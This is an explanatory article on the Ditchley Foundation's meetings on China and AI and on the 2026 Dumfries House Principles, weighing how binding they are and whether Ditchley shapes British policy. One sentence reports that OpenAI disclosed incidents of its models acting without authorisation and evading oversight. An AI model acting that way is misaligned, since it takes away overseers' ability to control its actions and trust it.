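The foundation's September 2022 conference was about China after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. None of the 35 people on the published participant list gave a job at an organisation in mainland China, though one taught at the University of Hong Kong. The foundation's note, *China and the world* (2022), argues for long-term competition with China but distinguishes this from permanent containment, and it calls for direct hotlines between Washington and Beijing. The note also treats Xi Jinping's third term as secured, which happened only that October, so at least part of it reflects events after the conference.

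Over the next two years the discussions turned to how far the two economies would separate. At an April 2023 conference with many business participants, the Ditchley Foundation recorded a strong argument that some decoupling from China was "inevitable though unfortunate". In October 2024 participants discussed how American allies should prepare for the presidential election. They also discussed the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy, under which Washington tightly restricts a few critical technologies and leaves most other trade alone. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Special Relationships in Uncertain Times* (2024), most expected the restrictions to widen and tighten. Companies would then avoid even some permitted trade because it might soon be restricted too.

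Most participants also doubted that Europe could follow a separate policy on China for long. One objected that the European Union did not want to be "a copilot in an American fighter jet aimed at Beijing". By September 2025, allies were also trying to protect themselves against American unpredictability, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley's September conference in the US focuses on Indo-Pacific strategy* (2025). Participants thought the main threat from China might be cyberattacks on communications, energy and finance rather than an invasion of Taiwan.

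The Ditchley Foundation's *The US and its allies at 250* (2026), on a conference held that June, describes a contest with China for global leadership that "should be winnable" if the allies coordinate. Adjusted for differences in prices, it puts China's economy at 1.4 times the size of America's, and the combined economic power of the United States and its allies at about double China's. If both comparisons use the same measure, the allies account for nearly two-thirds of that combined total. They supply a much smaller share of the computing power for frontier AI, so the figures overstate their position in AI.

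The September 2026 conference at Greentree asked who was winning the contest over AI. The outline in the Ditchley Foundation's *Contested ground* (2026) contrasts two national strategies. The United States is racing to build frontier AI first, in the belief that its lead will compound beyond a certain level of capability. China is concentrating on deploying AI across its whole economy as early as possible. If the United States is right, a lead of a few months could become decisive. If it is wrong, the country that uses ordinary AI more widely may gain more. The foundation has published no findings from the conference, but the outline gives its purpose as keeping the political West "united and ahead of the authoritarian challenge". In 2018 the foundation had treated a contest to dominate AI as something to avoid.

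### Shared dangers and allied advantage

The argument for talking to Chinese scientists is that some dangers do not depend on who builds the AI. An uncontrolled system, or one that helps terrorists make weapons, could harm both countries. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) call such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, drawing on experience of track II diplomacy, or unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments. Heide had helped to organise the Ditchley dialogue. Noema, whose publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, compares the series with the Cold War conferences at which scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. Both assessments come from informed advocates of such talks. However, scientists cannot commit their governments, and a government can praise a statement while its companies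 carry on racing.

The case for the allied meetings is that countries without their own AI capacity will have little say in how others use it, and could lose services they rely on. But if each side prepares for the other to win, both have a reason to go faster. Some participants in the discussions behind Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) also doubted that competition made sense for Britain. They thought Britain could not outcompete China in developing AI and should recognise what it already gained from cooperation.

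The two aims conflict in places. The 2023 signatories wanted governments to "rein in reckless competition" and frontier developers to spend a third of their research money on safety. A country that did this alone would risk falling behind, whereas the 2025 terms of reference assumed that democracies had to keep pace with their adversaries. The signatories also wanted advances in safety shared widely, which becomes harder as the United States tightens its restrictions on critical technology, especially if the same research would make a model more capable.

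Elsewhere the aims support each other. The 2025 terms expressed a fear that a rival would develop AI in secret. The 2023 signatories proposed registering and monitoring large data centres, which could reduce that danger if China took part and allowed outside checks. The 2022 note combined competition with hotlines, and the 2025 working group was at least due to discuss backchannels.

The published summaries do not record participants weighing one aim against the other. There is also no evidence that the allied conferences obstructed the scientists, who have met in China twice since 2023. But the balance of Ditchley's own programme has shifted, and its published descriptions of the 2025 and 2026 meetings on AI and on China mention no Chinese participants.

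## The Dumfries House Principles and the evidence of influence on policy

The Dumfries House Principles are the closest Ditchley has come to a public agreement with frontier AI companies, and newspapers in Ghana and Singapore reported them. The foundation names six participating companies, all American or American-owned, so the principles came from a narrower group than the Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023.

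### From Ayrshire to Buckingham Palace

King Charles III held the first meeting on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. According to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, the guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, also came. According to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026), people from Anthropic attended too. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, drawing on Politico's reporting, had named Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, as another guest.

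A royal official had told Politico beforehand that the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". On the day, however, he called the development of AI "intriguing and deeply concerning", spoke of its "existential dangers" in the wrong hands, and asked whether people did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". CryptoSlate's *King Charles decrees ‘rapidly advancing AI’ needs to be ‘safe and secure’* reported that he had also addressed the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

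The AI industry was arguing about how fast it should move. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a grave warning about the technology's risks, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded with an essay suggesting that the industry might need to slow down. One of his proposals was a plan that companies and countries would coordinate. Huang had criticised the idea. The day before the meeting, OpenAI had reported six incidents in which its models did things such as acting without authorisation or evading oversight.

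The King asked his guests to consider which "fundamental principles" should guide AI. The Ditchley Foundation says the aim was to find out whether the guests could "collectively" champion a set of such principles. It then ran confidential discussions for about eleven weeks. The King later acknowledged that participants had disagreed, but the foundation did not say in its announcement what they disagreed about, who drafted the principles or what was dropped from earlier drafts.

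The foundation published the result on 4 December, and the King gave a reception for the contributors at Buckingham Palace. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended.

### The ten principles

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), from a small news site, and The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from a Ghanaian newspaper, give the headings in the same order:

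1. AI is "an essential engine of human progress".
2. It is "common sense" to show prudence at the frontier.
3. AI "must serve" both people and the environment.
4. Those who hold power have responsibilities, and it "should not be unaccountable".
5. Where "stakes are ultimate", human accountability "must hold".
6. The principles apply in the physical world too, not only in the digital one.
7. AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design".
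8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work that "contributes to human dignity".
10. AI can and should extend the benefits of education for young and disadvantaged people.

The verbs are a fair guide to how demanding each heading is. Only the two headings on serving people and the environment and on human accountability contain "must". Those on safety, honesty and fair sharing use "should". The headings on progress and prudence state opinions and don't call for any action. None of the ten specifies who has to act, by what date, or how an outsider could tell whether they had.

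The heading on accountability is also easy to misread. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), another Associated Press report, paraphrases it as a rule that humans must always be in control of the technology. But the heading applies only where the stakes are "ultimate", and it concerns accountability, not control. A company could let an AI agent work unsupervised and still be accountable for any damage it caused.

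Each principle comes with more specific "practical implications". According to Thesis9, citing Politico's report, anyone affected by the gravest decisions about health, justice, education or security should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part. The implications also include particular protection from manipulation for children and vulnerable adults, and a warning to builders of data centres that projects that damage the environment or go ahead without involving local communities may not be environmentally or politically sustainable.

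The right of appeal is the closest the text comes to a testable promise. But a hospital or court would have to provide the appeal, and the company that sold them the model could say that this was their responsibility. The right is also partly old, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has since 2018 given people a right to human intervention in certain decisions made entirely by machine.

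Developers should also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News. The willingness of competing companies to associate their names with that phrase has some value, even with the qualifier "potential". The Ditchley Foundation deliberately left some larger questions open, such as what form AI will finally take and what it would mean for people to no longer be the only source of advanced intelligence.

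### Whether the companies signed

Press reports disagree about the companies' role. The New Statesman writes that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "agreed to" the principles, and Thesis9 goes further, calling the companies signatories to a statement of values. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), says more cautiously that the guidelines were "developed with" them. Constantin (2026) writes in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley developed the text in talks with participants.

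Accounts that describe people from the technology companies as contributors to the Principles, rather than the companies as signatories, are right. The Ditchley Foundation counts people from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among "those who have contributed to the development of the Principles". Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories. If these six companies had signed, the foundation would have had every reason to announce it.

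It is harder to rule out that the participants "agreed" to the text, since people who spend weeks on a text and then come to the party presumably find it acceptable. But they may have agreed as individuals rather than for their organisations. People attend the Ditchley Foundation's own conferences in a personal capacity, and the Foundation does not say in its announcement whether the same terms applied to these discussions.

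Of the six companies, OpenAI has given the principles the strongest public support. George Osborne, the former chancellor who now runs its work with national governments, welcomed them in Ditchley's announcement and said that developers have a responsibility to ensure "safety sets the pace of progress". His statement about safety is stronger than anything in the ten headings, and a critic could fairly cite it against OpenAI. The announcement quotes nobody from the other five companies. Hassabis praised the principles elsewhere, but that does not commit Google DeepMind to a policy.

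### Prudence, Nvidia and the White House accord

Nvidia is a good test of how much the wording requires, because Huang had stated his position at the September meeting. He opposed a general slowdown and thought each company should develop its technology safely and test it before release. If a product was not safe enough, he said, "we should hold it back and keep engineering", as the industry had always done. Eleven weeks later, his company was among the contributors to a text that describes prudence at the frontier as common sense.

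He need not have changed his mind. Holding back an unsafe product is prudent, and so is Amodei's coordinated slowdown. The two men disagree about whether each company can be trusted to judge the danger on its own. The heading does not address that question, so both could support it and carry on as before. It probably had to leave the question out to keep both companies in the discussion.

The scientists' 2023 statement, by contrast, made demands specific enough for anyone to check whether a company or government has complied. But the people who could accept specific limits in 2023 did not run the big Western AI companies. When companies came in 2026, the resulting text set no such limits.

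Companies do sometimes accept deadlines. On 29 September 2026, less than two weeks after the Dumfries House meeting, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

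| | Dumfries House Principles | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies named | Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon | Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX |
| What they did | Contributed to the text | Made voluntary commitments |
| Deadlines | None in the ten headings | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Outside checks | None | Auditors whom the companies hire |

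Four of the companies appear in both columns. On 1 January a journalist can ask Nvidia to name its auditor, but a commitment to prudence can't be checked in this way. Under the accord, a company still has some influence over the auditor it chooses and pays, and it doesn't have to follow the auditor's advice. Even so, the accord shows that these companies will accept dated commitments, which the Dumfries House text lacks. The King, who can offer them an invitation, has less leverage than an American president, who can offer contracts and threaten regulation.

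### Criticism and the foundation's answer

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had helped to convene the 2023 dialogue, welcomed the principles but was plainly unsatisfied. He told the BBC that recent cyberattacks, and the threat AI poses to encryption, meant companies could not continue as if they alone decided what happens. According to Thesis9, his wider argument is that governments have been courting AI companies with incentives while the companies themselves warn that their products are dangerous. His complaint is mostly about governments, and a set of principles could not resolve it.

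Voluntary pledges also depend on trust. At a Senate hearing the day before the launch, the American senator Jack Reed claimed that Huang could not be trusted to tell the truth, according to The New Statesman.

The foundation says it wanted to describe human values and limits "against which we might judge our choices", not "to prescribe a regulatory system". James Arroyo, its director, called the principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story", and the King said they could never be the final word. Hassabis told the palace reception that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. He also warned that time to get the science right was running short, and called for roughly ten times more money and talent for research on safety and security.

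This is a reasonable defence against anyone who expected a law, but the principles should still be judged by whether they help people make difficult choices. They help least with the choice that divided the industry in September, whether to release a powerful model quickly or wait. Someone who wants to release it can cite human progress and someone who wants to wait can cite prudence, because the headings do not rank the two. The principles are more useful when a company does something that few people would defend, such as designing a product to manipulate children. Thesis9 argues that campaigners and regulators could then point to the gap between the company's words and its conduct. They could, but a company that never signed the principles can easily reply that it never agreed to them.

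In Ditchley's announcement, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, called the principles a "welcome contribution" and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice. Most of that work is still to be done. For Lazar, it means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong.

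Such a meeting may be worth holding even if the text is thin. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Buckingham Palace has "a certain sort of cachet", and that Britain has a voice in the debate without being one of the two leading AI powers. Rivals who rarely agree in public spent the autumn working on a common text. If they now find it easier to phone each other in an emergency, that would matter more than the wording, though outsiders may never hear about it.

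The principles may have influenced Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement on AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), this "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact clearly overlaps with the principles, but Burnham announced his plan four days before Ditchley published them. His AI minister had been at Dumfries House in September, so either could have influenced the other. The shared ideas could also have come from elsewhere, since the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 that already covered transparency, safety and accountability. None of the ten headings in the Dumfries House Principles corresponds to independent checks, which are probably the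 hardest part of the compact for companies to accept.

### What three participants from 2023 did next

An earlier sequence of events looks like more promising evidence of influence. In April 2023, two months after Ditchley's conference on foundation models, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had attended the conference, as chair. He was still chair at that November's summit, where, according to CryptoSlate, he said that uncontrolled advances could outpace safeguards. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

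Matt Clifford, another investor at the conference, became one of the prime minister's two representatives preparing for the summit. He later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a third participant, was an AI policy adviser in the government's science and technology department and helped set up the institute.

Three of the 41 people at one conference went on to shape British policy on the subject they had discussed there. All three would have been plausible choices without Ditchley. Clifford already chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. Hogarth had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". Ministers were much more likely to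 have read that essay than a Director's Note.

Ditchley and ministers both look for people who are already prominent in a subject. If both choose from the same small group, some guests will end up in government even if the conferences have no effect. A fair test would compare the guests with similar experts whom Ditchley did not invite, but nobody seems to have tried this.

The timing also makes influence harder to establish. Two months is very little time for officials to design a taskforce and get £100 million from the Treasury, so they were probably working on it before the conference. Hogarth's essay has much in common with the 2023 note's argument for a slowdown, but he may have arrived with that view, picked it up there, or disagreed with whoever put it forward. The Ditchley Rule prevents anyone who was present from saying which.

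A smaller claim, that the meeting influenced a later appointment, is plausible. The government's chief scientific adviser spent two days in the same house as two future leaders of the government's AI work, and people tend to appoint those they have met. Establishing even this would require an official's account of the appointment or records from the time.

### Citations

Citations in official documents could be firmer evidence, depending on what they cite. If a minister mentions Ditchley in Parliament, or a department lists a trip there, that proves only that someone attended. A government paper that adopted a proposal and credited the conference would be much stronger evidence. The Ditchley Rule allows such credit but doesn't require it, so officials can use an idea from a conference without naming its source, and a lack of citations would not prove a lack of influence.

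The UN telecommunications agency included the "Ditchley Statement" in its 2025 report on AI governance. The scientists wrote that statement, so its inclusion is evidence that Ditchley was a useful venue. It is little evidence of whether the foundation's own conferences influenced policy.

### Ditchley beside Wilton Park and St George's House

Ditchley is one of several British institutions that host private talks in grand houses. Two of the most similar are Wilton Park in West Sussex and St George's House in Windsor Castle.

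| | Who convenes | Who comes | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | An independent charity | Politicians, officials, executives and researchers, mainly from allied democracies | Director's Notes or short summaries, sometimes with participants' names |
| Wilton Park | An executive agency of the Foreign Office | Diplomats, officials and experts from many countries | Reports that give a rapporteur's interpretation |
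| St George's House | A charity within the College of St George, which Prince Philip helped to found in 1966 | People from public life, business, universities and the church | Reports on some of its consultations |

All three rely on confidentiality, so their reports share the weakness of a Director's Note. Wilton Park has the most direct influence on policy because it belongs to the department that might act on participants' conclusions, but guests may wonder whether they are in a discussion or a piece of British diplomacy. Ditchley can offer more distance from ministers, but has to hope that its guests will pass the ideas on after they leave.

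Royal patronage of this kind of meeting is at least sixty years old, as St George's House shows. The King's contribution in 2026 was the guest list. Arroyo said the gathering "would not have been possible" without him, and the 2023 dialogue had depended on four well-known scientists to convene it. Ditchley helped to produce both texts, but its invitation was not what brought the most important guests to either meeting.
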